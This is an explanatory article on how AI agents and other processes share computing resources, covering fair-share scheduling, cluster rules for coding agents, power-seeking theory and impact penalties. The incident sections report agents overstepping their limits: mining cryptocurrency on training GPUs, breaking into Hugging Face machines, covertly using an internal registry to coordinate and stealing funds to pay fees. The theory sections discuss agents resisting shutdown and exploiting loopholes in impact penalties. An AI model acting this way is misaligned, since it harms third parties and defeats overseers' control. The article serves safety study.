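# Impact penalties and resource moderation for AI processes that share computing resources

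## What does it mean for a process to take an outsized share?

In computing, resource moderation means taking less of a shared resource than one could. It is needed wherever several running programs share processors, memory, storage or a network. Engineers were working on it decades before anyone built AI agents, programs where an AI model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. A *process* is a running program that requests resources, either an ordinary program or an AI agent.

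For example, researchers typically reach a university computing cluster through a few login nodes, shared machines where they edit files, compile small programs and submit jobs. They are supposed to send heavy computation to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and starts each one on a compute node when there is room. Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to build and test a large software package, and the agent runs the build on a login node, using every processor core. The build may finish sooner because it skips the queue, but commands become very slow for everyone else on that node.

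*Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC), warns that an agent that compiles a large project or leaves a long-lived process on a login node degrades the system for everyone. Any nontrivial computation must go through the scheduler with an explicit time limit, which protects the researcher's allocation and the shared queue from jobs that an agent starts and loses track of. The researcher is responsible for everything the agent does, as if they had typed the commands themselves, and staff may stop a disruptive agent without notice. The harm falls mainly on other users and not at all on the agent's task. Economists call harm that one party's use imposes on others an *externality*.

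Other centres set different limits. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, last updated in July 2026, warns that one agent can slow a login node for hundreds of users, and the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits computationally intensive agent activity there. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, and Case Western's *HPC Good Conduct* both tell users not to run agents on login nodes at all. These operators' rules for working systems are good evidence that the people who run clusters expect the problem, but they give little indication of how often it happens.

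### What processes share, and how fast it can change hands

A login node is a *common-pool resource*, meaning many users can draw on it and each one's use depletes or congests it. The resources that processes share in this way differ in how quickly an operator can move them from one process to another.

Processor time is the fastest resource to reassign, because an operating system hands it out in short slices and can give the next slice to another process. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes how Linux divides processor time among control groups, which are sets of processes whose use the system counts together. Each group has a weight, and the groups that can use the processor at a given moment receive cycles in proportion to their weights. Network bandwidth can also be reassigned quickly, since each packet occupies the line only briefly.

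Memory is harder to move because it holds a process's data. The kernel documentation calls it "stateful", and when an administrator moves a process to another group, the memory it has already used stays charged to the old group. A textbook account from Kent State University lists memory as preemptable, meaning the system can take it away without ill effects. Both descriptions are defensible, because an operating system can copy a process's data to disk and restore it later, but the copying takes time, and a system that runs out of room may have to kill a process instead.

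Coding agents make this harder because their memory use comes in spikes. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured two models and found a peak 15.4 times the average. Reserving the peak for every agent leaves most of the memory idle most of the time, while reserving the average risks a shortage if several agents spike at once. The figure comes from one agent framework and one benchmark, so it may not apply to other agents.

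Files occupy storage until somebody deletes them, but a process can also burden a storage system by searching it. NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, written for users of a US atmospheric research centre, points out that assistants often search the file tree to orient themselves. On a shared file system, those searches all query the same metadata servers, which track where files are, so a search through a large tree slows the file system for every user.

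Model-service quotas are the newest item on the list. A company that hosts an AI model has a limited number of processors, so it caps how much each customer may use the model in a given period. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced weekly limits in July 2025 and estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Its notice, which Willison (2025) reproduced, cited one user who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars in model usage on a $200 plan. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, the company also told subscribers that running Claude around the clock in the background was affecting capacity for everyone. A customer who has used up a weekly quota has to wait for the next week's, even though the provider can immediately give the next request's computing time to another customer.

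### Fair shares and outsized shares

A *fair share* is the part of a resource that a stated allocation rule assigns to a process when demand exceeds supply. The simplest rule is an equal split, in which each of n users gets 1/n of the resource. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, starts from this rule. An equal split wastes capacity when a process needs less than 1/n, because the remainder goes unused while other processes go short.

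Max-min fairness repairs this. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, define it by three conditions. No user receives more than it requests. No other allocation that meets the first condition gives the worst-off user more. And the second condition still holds when one sets that user and its allocation aside and looks at the rest. For a single resource of capacity C, with demands dᵢ that add up to more than C, the conditions reduce to a short formula:

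aᵢ = min(f, dᵢ), with f chosen so that the allocations aᵢ add up to C.

Here f is a common ceiling. Processes that want less than f get all they want, and the others get f each.

Rutgers' *Max-min Fair Share Algorithm*, a teaching page adapted from a textbook by Keshav, works through an example in which four processes demand 2, 2.6, 4 and 5 from a capacity of 10. An equal split gives each process 2.5. The first needs only 2, so the other three split the remaining 0.5 and have about 2.67 each. The second needs only 2.6, so the last two split its surplus. The final shares are 2, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.7.

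An *outsized share* is a share above the fair share, held while other processes are requesting the capacity. If the fourth process takes the 5 units it requested, the other three have 5 left between them, or about 1.67 each under the same rule. All three fall short, including the two with modest demands that the fair allocation would have met in full. The fourth process gains 2.3 units over its fair share, all of them taken from the other three.

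One choice in defining an outsized share is whether everyone has an equal claim. Demers and colleagues note that max-min fairness assumes they do, but operators often assign weights instead. In *Solaris System Resource Manager*, Gunther describes a weighted scheduler that guarantees a user with 10 of 100 shares at least 10% of the processor. Weighting can mean long response times for users with few shares. In Gunther's performance model (a calculation, not a measurement on live users), response time for a user with 6 of 100 shares rises from 1.8 to 55.6 time units as the other groups come online, whereas an equal split would have given 5. Nobody in that scenario takes an outsized share, because everyone is within the stated rule, so objecting to the outcome means objecting to how the shares were assigned.

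The other choice is what counts as one user. Demers and colleagues consider the sender, the receiver, the pair of them and the individual process, and find a drawback in each. Counting by process encourages people to start more processes. If an agent starts nine *child processes* (processes started by another process, which may act on its behalf) and someone else runs one process, the agent gets ten of eleven equal shares, about 91% of the processor. Counting by owner would make its fair share half. Gunther describes the same loophole in traditional Unix schedulers, which favoured a greedy user who ran many short processes.

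### Why a large share of an idle machine harms nobody

A share counts as outsized under this definition only if it is "held while other processes want the capacity". If the other three processes in the example were removed, the fourth would use 5 of the machine's 10 units, nearly twice its earlier fair share, and nobody would be worse off. Holding it to 2.7 would leave 7.3 units idle for no one's benefit. Real schedulers work on this principle. Under the one Gunther describes, two users with equal shares are each guaranteed at least 50%, but a user who is alone on the machine gets 100%. The kernel documentation's term for such a rule is "work-conserving", meaning that only groups that can use the resource at the moment take part in the division.

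So the amount a process uses is, by itself, a poor measure of whether its share is outsized. A rule based on consumption alone would flag a large but harmless overnight job and could miss a small process that slows down a busy login node.

A share that is harmless when a process takes it can become harmful later. When a second user arrives on Gunther's machine, the scheduler needs roughly seconds to minutes to reduce the first user's share from 100% to 50%. Memory and storage are a larger problem because a process can keep them after others need them. A process that fills an empty disk at midnight harms no one at the time, but it still holds the disk at nine in the morning, when others may need the space. Moderation therefore has to include releasing resources like these.

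### Three places where moderation can sit

The system that allocates a resource can moderate how much each process takes without the process's cooperation. Linux lets an administrator give a group of processes a weight, an upper limit, a protected minimum or an exclusive allocation. Fair queueing, which Demers and colleagues analysed and simulated, does the equivalent for a network gateway, a machine that forwards packets from many senders. In their version, the gateway keeps a separate queue for each conversation between a sender and a receiver and serves the queues in turn, adjusting for packet length, so a sender that transmits too fast only lengthens its own queue.

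Moderation can also come from a price or signal that the process faces. A process that must pay for each slice of processor time has a reason to put off low-value work. A *congestion signal*, such as a lost packet, indicates that total demand exceeds capacity, and a well-behaved sender slows down in response. The process keeps its original goal, but the cost of pursuing that goal or the information available to the process changes.

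A designer can also build moderation into the process's own objective, so that the process has no incentive to take more even where more is free and permitted. The designer might give it a *bounded goal*, whose value stops rising once the process has enough, or subtract from its reward an *impact penalty* proportional to how much its actions change the world.

The safety layer that USC put around coding agents on its clusters shows how the first and third of these differ in practice. One part is a file of cluster rules that the model reads at the start of every session. USC CARC describes the file as guidance and not a hard stop, and it works only if the agent follows the rules. Another part is a check that runs before each shell command or file action. It blocks heavy computation on a login node, regardless of the agent's intent, and tells the agent to move the work to the scheduler.

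On this comparison, the allocator looks like the better place to impose restraint. In the classic argument for this, Demers and colleagues pointed out that a gateway that serves packets first come, first served leaves all restraint to the senders, so one that transmits fast enough can take an arbitrarily large fraction of the line's capacity. They argued that it is unrealistic to expect every sender to show restraint, because hardware and software malfunction and people may alter the algorithms on their own machines to gain at others' expense. Anyone who proposes to rely on a process's own objective has to answer this argument.

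An allocator protects only the resources it controls. A gateway governs its own outgoing line, and a scheduler governs the jobs that users submit to it. An agent working on a single task may use a login node, a shared file system and a model service in another company's data centre, and no one party allocates all of them. Even within one cluster, control can be incomplete. USC CARC notes that a user can install a separate copy of one of the agents, and that a hard boundary would also need network and credential controls. Allocators also lack information about how much each request is worth. Demers and colleagues conceded that some senders, such as file servers, deserve more bandwidth than others and that gateways had no adequate way to identify them. Where there is neither an allocator nor a price, any restraint has to come from the process or the person who runs it.

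### Computation as an ecosystem

The idea of computing without a central allocator goes back to the late 1980s. *The Ecology of Computation* (Huberman, 1988) collected articles that applied ecology, game theory, market mechanisms and evolutionary biology to large networks of computers. In a magazine article of the same title, Huberman contrasted closed systems, where a central scheduler with global knowledge runs the programs, with open systems, where processes decide locally how to use resources, using imperfect and sometimes late or inconsistent information. He compared the processes in an open system to the members of a biological community.

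Mark Miller and Eric Drexler took an economic approach. In *Markets and Computation* they described software spread across a distributed system that "serves different owners pursuing different goals". This is close to a *shared computing ecosystem*, a set of processes with different owners or goals that draw on the same limited resources and affect one another. They expected fixed operating-system rules to fail badly in large, mixed systems because knowledge of each task's value is scattered among thousands of programmers. They proposed making each program accountable for the cost of its activity and letting it trade, and *Incentive Engineering* sketched auctions for processor time and rents for storage. No such systems yet existed, and *Markets and Computation* has a section explaining why.

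Miller and Drexler wrote that leaving resource decisions to programs makes sense only if something leads the programs toward choices that serve the general interest. They thought properly functioning prices could do this, and did not ask the programs to be considerate. Hogg (1995) pointed out in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* that even a system built for a single overall goal can run into public-goods problems, in which everyone enjoys a common good whether or not they contributed to it. Conflicting incentives are the familiar cause, but Hogg showed that limited information can also produce these problems.

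## Why would a self-interested process take more than it needs?

A process may take more than its task requires because it is competing with other processes, which would get part of whatever it leaves. It may have a goal that more computing power helps it achieve, even if no other process is using the machine. Or its task may give it no reason to track what it uses and release it afterwards. These causes can look alike from outside, as a busy processor or a full disk, but they respond to different remedies. If the competitors leave, a process that was only competing with them no longer has a reason to take more, but a process with an open-ended goal still does. A time limit may be enough for a process that is only careless.

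### Rivalry over a common pool

*A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of teaching slides that draws largely on the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*, includes a small model of bandwidth sharing. Each of n processes chooses how much of a network line to demand, an amount x between 0 and 1. Call the total demand X. If X reaches 1, the network fails and nobody gets anything. Below that point, each process earns

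x(1 − X).

The factor 1 − X works like the value of one unit of bandwidth, which falls as the line fills up. On a nearly empty line a unit is worth almost 1, and on a line that is 90% full it is worth 0.1. A process that demands more gets more units, but it also lowers the value of every unit on the line, including those that other processes hold.

To find the selfish solution, let t be the amount that all the other processes demand together. The process then chooses x to maximise x(1 − t − x). The derivative with respect to x is 1 − t − 2x, and setting it to zero gives x = (1 − t)/2. In words, the process should take half of whatever the others leave. If all n processes follow this rule, they all demand the same amount, so t = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

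x = 1/(n + 1).

This is an equilibrium, meaning no process can do better by changing its demand while the others keep theirs. Each process earns 1/(n + 1)².

If the processes could agree to maximise their combined earnings, X(1 − X), their total demand X would be 1/2. Each would demand 1/(2n) and earn 1/(4n).

Nine selfish processes each demand 0.1, which fills the line to 90%, and each earns 0.010. At the joint optimum, each demands about 0.056, the line is half full, and each earns 0.028. The selfish processes therefore take nearly twice as much bandwidth but earn a little over a third as much.

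The processes would all earn more if they agreed to hold back, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement. If eight processes keep their demands to 0.056 each, the ninth does best by demanding 0.278, which raises its earnings from 0.028 to 0.077. The other eight then earn only 0.015 each, and combined earnings fall from 0.25 to 0.20. A process also loses by holding back alone. If it cuts its demand to 0.056 while the other eight stay at 0.1, its earnings fall from 0.010 to 0.008, while the others' earnings rise to 0.014 each.

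The cause is an externality. When a process demands a little more, every unit on the line loses value, but the process bears the loss only on its own units. In the nine-process equilibrium, the other eight hold 0.8 of the 0.9 units in use, so eight-ninths of the loss falls on them. A process that is alone on the line bears the whole loss itself, and its selfish choice is also the best one. The gap widens as more processes join:

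| Processes | Selfish demand, each | Total selfish demand | Selfish earnings, each | Earnings at the joint optimum, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

No process in this game takes an outsized share. Each selfish process demands 0.1 of the line, less than the 0.111 it would get if an operator divided the whole line equally among the nine. Yet all nine are much worse off than they could be. A rule that divides up the full capacity is therefore not enough when service gets worse long before capacity runs out. In this game, the operator would have to divide up only half the line.

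The model is theoretical and leaves a lot out. It assumes that the processes are identical, choose only once and know the total, and that no allocator divides the resource among them. On a real network link with fair queueing, a sender that transmits too fast mostly delays itself, so it has much less reason to do so. The model fits best where that protection is missing, such as on a login node without limits or a file system whose metadata servers handle everyone's requests.

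A process can also burden others by where it puts its load. The same slides describe internet providers that each pay only for traffic inside their own networks. The providers send no more traffic than they need to, but each hands outbound packets to the next network as soon as it can. As a result, two packets with different destinations crowd through the same exchange point, even though another pair of routes would be better overall.

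Gunther assumed that human users compete and will usurp resources to get their work done if they can. He based this on his experience in performance consulting and gave no measurements. He attributed the old Unix loophole that favoured users with many short processes to the design that kept the machine responsive to people typing commands, and did not consider it a defect. Once every user exploits the loophole, their shares return to where they began, but the machine has more processes to manage.

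### When the processes share a goal

Conflicting interests drive the bandwidth game, but the problem may persist even if one designer builds all the processes to serve a single goal. Hogg found that limited information can cause a public-goods problem even in distributed problem solving, where many programs work on parts of one problem. This happens because the programs act at different times and may have outdated information. Hogg also proposed some techniques for reducing the damage.

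The bandwidth game can illustrate the point, with numbers that are not Hogg's. Suppose all nine processes aim only to maximize combined earnings. That requires the line to be exactly half full, so each process demands the shortfall, 1/2 − t. If they act one after another with accurate information, the first takes half the line and the rest take nothing, which is an odd division but gives the highest possible combined earnings. But suppose all nine read the same slightly old report that the line is empty. Each demands 0.5, total demand is 4.5, and the network fails. If they all detect the failure and withdraw together, the next report again shows an empty line, and the network can fail again.

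Making these processes less selfish would not help, because none of them is selfish. They need fresher information or some way to take turns. A company that runs many copies of one agent on its own cluster can have the same problem, because a shared owner and goal do not by themselves stop the copies from overloading a machine.

### Resources that help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave a reason for taking more that applies even without competitors. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. He called this and several similar tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

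In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that a powerful chess-playing robot would try to steal resources unless someone designed it very carefully. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so those actions usually include acquiring them. A goal of winning at chess includes nothing about other people, so the robot would not count the harm to whoever loses the resources as a reason against taking them.

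The argument carries over easily to a cluster. A chess program can use more processor time to examine more moves, and there is no obvious point at which extra time stops helping. The same is true of a program that searches for a mathematical proof or tunes a model. The argument applies less well to a program that compiles a package and then has nothing left to do.

A resource can be useful without being worth taking. Extra processors may come with a long wait in a queue or a risk that staff will stop the job, and a system that weighs its options would take those drawbacks into account. The argument also applies only to systems that can plan about their own resources, which most ordinary programs can't do. Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently advanced systems, and in 2008 he was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. He also expected such systems to be driven to use resources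 efficiently, but an efficient system doesn't necessarily take less. If its goal is open-ended, it can use whatever it saves to pursue that goal further.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Other researchers thought the worry came from imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

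They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from a distribution of possible goals, and V*(s, γ) is the greatest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state s if R were its goal. This value is the goal's *attainable utility*. E averages over goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change, and the fraction in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

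In a simple case, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Three such options give 3/4, and nine give 9/10. More options always help in this calculation, but each adds less than the one before, so if acquiring each option reduced the agent's reward even slightly, the loss would at some point outweigh the gain.

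The theorem is about which actions are optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function and considering every way of reshuffling its numbers among the states. Suppose a process can exit now, which leads to outcome A, or keep its memory and later settle in outcome B or C. The outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six possible orders, exiting is best only in the two where A is worth 3. In the other four, a patient process does better by keeping its memory.

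The general version compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the two sets do not overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes, at least as many reshufflings favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents therefore tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single outcome with no way out, while staying active leaves many outcomes open.

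The paper's most relevant claim for shared computing is a conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Turner and colleagues extrapolate this from their results, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower others. Their theorem shows that keeping options open is often optimal, but this takes something from another process only if the options are scarce, and on an idle machine they may not be.

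One objection to these assumptions is that developers don't choose an agent's goal at random. A software company rewards its coding agent for passing tests and perhaps for finishing quickly, and the reshuffled versions of that reward are mostly goals that no company would choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some versions are more likely than others. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem does apply to a single known reward function, but it describes the reshufflings of that function as a group, so the one the designer chose may be an exception.

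Optimality is also a strong assumption. The theorem applies to agents that find the best policy in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues concede that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect, but do not prove, that the main conclusions will carry over, because researchers are trying to bring trained agents closer to optimal behaviour.

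Taking the action that leads to more power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small counterexample with random rewards, in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and the other with a probability of 2/3. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly from one action can raise its average even when most goals do better with the other. On a cluster, a job that gathers spare memory in case it becomes useful may be diverting effort from its assigned task.

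The theorem is good evidence that the structure of a task can create an incentive to hold on to resources, even without any human-like desire for them, but it is weak evidence about what a particular trained agent will do.

### Carelessness

A careless process holds or uses more capacity than its task needs and gains nothing from the excess. The guidance from Purdue and NCAR described earlier is mostly about this kind of overuse: jobs that an agent starts and loses track of, and searches through a whole file tree to find one directory.

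An agent whose reward depends only on passing tests can repeat the same slow step twenty times and still pass, so training gives it no reason to stop. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team trained an open-source agent model called ROME. After unit tests had shown whether a task was complete, the team also checked the recorded runs for infinite loops and redundant operations, which the tests alone would not have caught.

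Carelessness can look like greed to other users. An agent whose memory use comes in short spikes, for example, may hold its peak allocation all day. One way to tell the two apart is to make the waste visible and the memory easy to release. A careless agent loses nothing by releasing it, so an instruction or an automatic timeout may be enough, but a process that benefits from the extra capacity has a reason to look for a way around the limit.

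### Agents that took computing resources nobody assigned to them

The ROME team also reported one of the clearest cases of an agent diverting computing resources. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward, the agent mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors (GPUs) provided for training. It also opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

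The first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training data. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had initiated the steps. *Let It Flow* reports that the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, but its account of the incident gives no figure for either.

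It is harder to say why the agent did it. Rivalry fits poorly because the account mentions no competing process that could have taken capacity from the agent. Carelessness also fits poorly because mining takes deliberate steps. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which suggests Omohundro's argument that agents acquire resources because they help with their goals. However, the account does not show the agent using the proceeds for its task or for anything else. The agent may also have been repeating something from its training text, or trying out actions that nothing in its reward discouraged. Of rivalry, carelessness and usefulness, usefulness fits best, but the evidence does not establish it as the cause.

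The link to an assigned task is clearer in an incident from July 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes how, during a cybersecurity evaluation, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also used an internal OpenAI software registry as a message board without authorisation. The attack ran from 8 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's report and an investigation by METR, a research nonprofit. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response.

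Usefulness fits this case well. The agents were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks, and they used other people's machines to do so. They coordinated with one another, unlike the rivals in the bandwidth game. The people harmed had no part in the evaluation. The case is limited as evidence about computing resources, though, because the main harm was the break-in. The figure of 41 is the number of machines the agents reached, and we can't tell from it how much processor time they used or whether Hugging Face's customers noticed a slowdown.

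Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged unauthorised access by their models, which the companies traced to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, the model changed another company's internal systems. Human carelessness explains how the models got out, but not why they used the access once they had it.

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports a smaller case, in which an OpenAI agent in a test took funds from someone else's account to pay for computation. The money was for "gas", the fee that a blockchain network charges for processing a transaction, which the agent had to pay to complete its task. This case is the simplest match for Omohundro's argument of all these cases, because the agent spent the stolen money directly on its goal.

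## How would an impact penalty restrain a process on a shared machine?

An impact penalty gives an AI agent a reason to count the memory it takes from others as a cost. It does this by changing the agent's own reward:

score = R − λD

An impact penalty scores an agent on R − λD, where R is the reward for the task, D measures how far the agent's actions move the world from a baseline, and λ (lambda) is the weight the designer gives to that deviation. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article about building cautious AI systems, describes a common version. The designer picks one policy to represent doing nothing and penalises every other policy in proportion to the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" is simpler to specify than a complete list of harms. A cluster's operator can't list every way a process could slow the cluster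 down, but might be able to measure how much the process has changed it.

An impact penalty can only restrain a process that compares its options by score. A compiler requests whatever memory its code specifies, so a penalty would not change its behavior. The penalty could still influence an agent deciding whether to launch the compiler.

### A machine with ten units of memory

Suppose a machine has 10 units of memory, all free, and a process can take 4 units, 9 units or none. The process gets a task reward of 1.0 with 4 units and 1.2 with 9, perhaps because the extra memory lets it finish a little sooner. Let D be the fraction of the machine's memory that other processes lose.

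| Units taken | R | D | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.30 | −1.50 |

The process prefers 4 units to 9 when λ is above 0.4, because 1.0 − 0.4λ is then greater than 1.2 − 0.9λ. It prefers 4 units to none when λ is below 2.5, because 1.0 − 0.4λ is then greater than 0. Between those two values, it takes 4 units and leaves 6.

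If the penalty weight λ is below 0.4, the process takes 9 units and leaves one for everyone else to share. If λ is above 2.5, the process takes nothing, so the whole machine is free for others but the task never gets done. Whoever started the process will then probably turn the penalty down or switch it off.

The penalty subtracts λ/10 per unit from the process's score. The first 4 units add 0.25 each and the next 5 add only 0.04 each, so the process stops at 4 if the penalty per unit is between those two amounts.

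The right λ depends on how the designer measures reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) showed for its own penalty that multiplying the reward and λ by the same constant leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. The same is true here. If someone rescales the rewards to 10 and 12, the right range for λ becomes 4 to 25. A λ of 1, which used to be safe, is now too low, and the process takes 9 units.

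Sometimes no λ will make the process choose 4 units. If 9 units earned 2.3 instead of 1.2, the process would prefer 4 units to 9 only when λ was above 2.6, but by then it would already prefer taking nothing. Raising λ would move it straight from 9 units to none. Each of the last five units would earn more than each of the first four, so a flat charge per unit that discouraged the last five would also discourage the first four. A charge per unit that rises with use can avoid this problem. For example, if D were the square of the fraction taken, the process would choose 4 units for any λ between 2 and 6.25.

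The penalty in this example also counts capacity that no other process has requested. On an otherwise idle machine, a process with λ = 1 still stops at 4 units and leaves 6 unused. The designer could instead count only units that other processes have requested and can't get. If the others request 3 units, taking 4 causes no shortfall and taking 9 leaves them 2 units short, so the process takes 9 unless λ is above 1. This wastes less capacity, but the process needs information about the other processes' requests.

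### What would have happened otherwise?

In the example, the baseline is obvious because nothing else on the machine changes. On a real machine, other jobs start and stop all the time, so the designer has to choose a baseline.

A starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the process began. Suppose all 10 units were free then, and a colleague's job later takes 3 of them. The machine now differs from its starting state, so the process is penalized for a change it didn't cause. The process could reduce the penalty by stopping the colleague's job. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, calls this the interference problem and sets the baseline aside because of it.

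An inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the process had never acted. The colleague's job would have started anyway, so it is part of the baseline and adds nothing to the process's penalty.

A stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the process did nothing at the current step, given everything that has happened so far. Turner and colleagues introduced it to avoid penalizing an agent repeatedly for one past action. Doing nothing therefore always has a penalty of zero. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* identifies this as a loophole for an agent that can hand its work to another agent and then do nothing.

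Doing nothing is sometimes a poor point of comparison, which is a problem for both inaction baselines. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car entering a curve, where doing nothing means crashing. Similarly, a process that stops halfway through writing a file may leave the file unreadable, and compared with that outcome, finishing the file counts as an impact. Arbital describes another failure, in which each of two agents would take over the whole task if the other stopped. Each can reason that its own actions make almost no difference, even though together they change a lot.

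### Undoing useful work

An inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own useful effects, which researchers call *offsetting*. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing items thrown away by mistake. It rescues a vase and collects the reward. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have been destroyed, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by throwing the vase away.

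An agent on a cluster might be rewarded for saving important files from an automatic purge. Once it has the reward for saving a file, the file's existence still counts as a deviation from the world in which the agent never acted, so the agent could reduce its penalty by deleting the file. Arbital has a more disturbing version, in which an AI system cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged.

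The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the agent has saved the file, doing nothing leaves it in place, so keeping it adds no penalty and deleting it would count as an impact.

However, a shared machine needs some offsetting. Naiff and Goel point out that if a robot opens a door to fetch groceries, we want it to close the door afterwards. Similarly, a process should release its memory when it no longer needs it. Suppose a process with λ = 1 holds 4 units of memory and has just finished its task. Under an inaction baseline, it is penalized 0.4 at every step until it releases them, so it releases them promptly. Under a stepwise baseline, it was penalized 0.4 only once, when it took them. After that, doing nothing means continuing to hold the memory, which adds no penalty. If the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, the process is even penalized 0.4 for releasing the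 memory, because this leaves others with more than they would have had if it had done nothing.

So the baseline that protects the rescued file also removes the reason to give memory back. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest a baseline in which the agent does nothing for a limited period, starting when it commits to a plan. This gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself within the period, but not to reverse old changes that other people have come to rely on. For a batch job, the natural period would be the length of the job, including the release of its memory. The agent that saves files could still offset within that period, so the compromise reduces the problem without removing it.

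### Two ways to measure the deviation

Counting lost memory units is simple but covers only one kind of harm. Researchers have looked for measures that would also detect harms nobody listed in advance, such as a broken vase or a deleted file.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures the states of the world that an agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. The reachability of state x from state s is

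Reach(s, x) = the largest achievable expected value of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x, and γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The deviation between the current state s and the baseline state b is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

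D(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Because of the max, making some states easier to reach doesn't offset the loss of others. Suppose a system has four states and γ is 1, so that delays don't matter. If an agent deletes the only copy of a dataset and this puts two of the states out of reach, the deviation is 0.5. If the agent instead fills a disk that it can later empty, the deviation is 0, because every state is still reachable.

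That last result is a drawback on a shared machine. A process that fills memory for a week and then frees it has done nothing irreversible, but other people couldn't use that memory for a week. Setting γ below 1 helps a little, because the penalty then counts the extra steps the agent needs to get back to states with free memory. But if the process can free everything in one step, the measured loss is small no matter how long it holds the memory.

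Relative reachability is also hard to compute because it requires a value for every pair of states. If each of 10 memory units can be free or belong to one of five processes, the machine has about 60 million states and more than three quadrillion pairs.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces the list of states with a set of extra goals, called auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i, the most reward the agent could collect for it, if the agent first takes action a in state s. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

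PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's new reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

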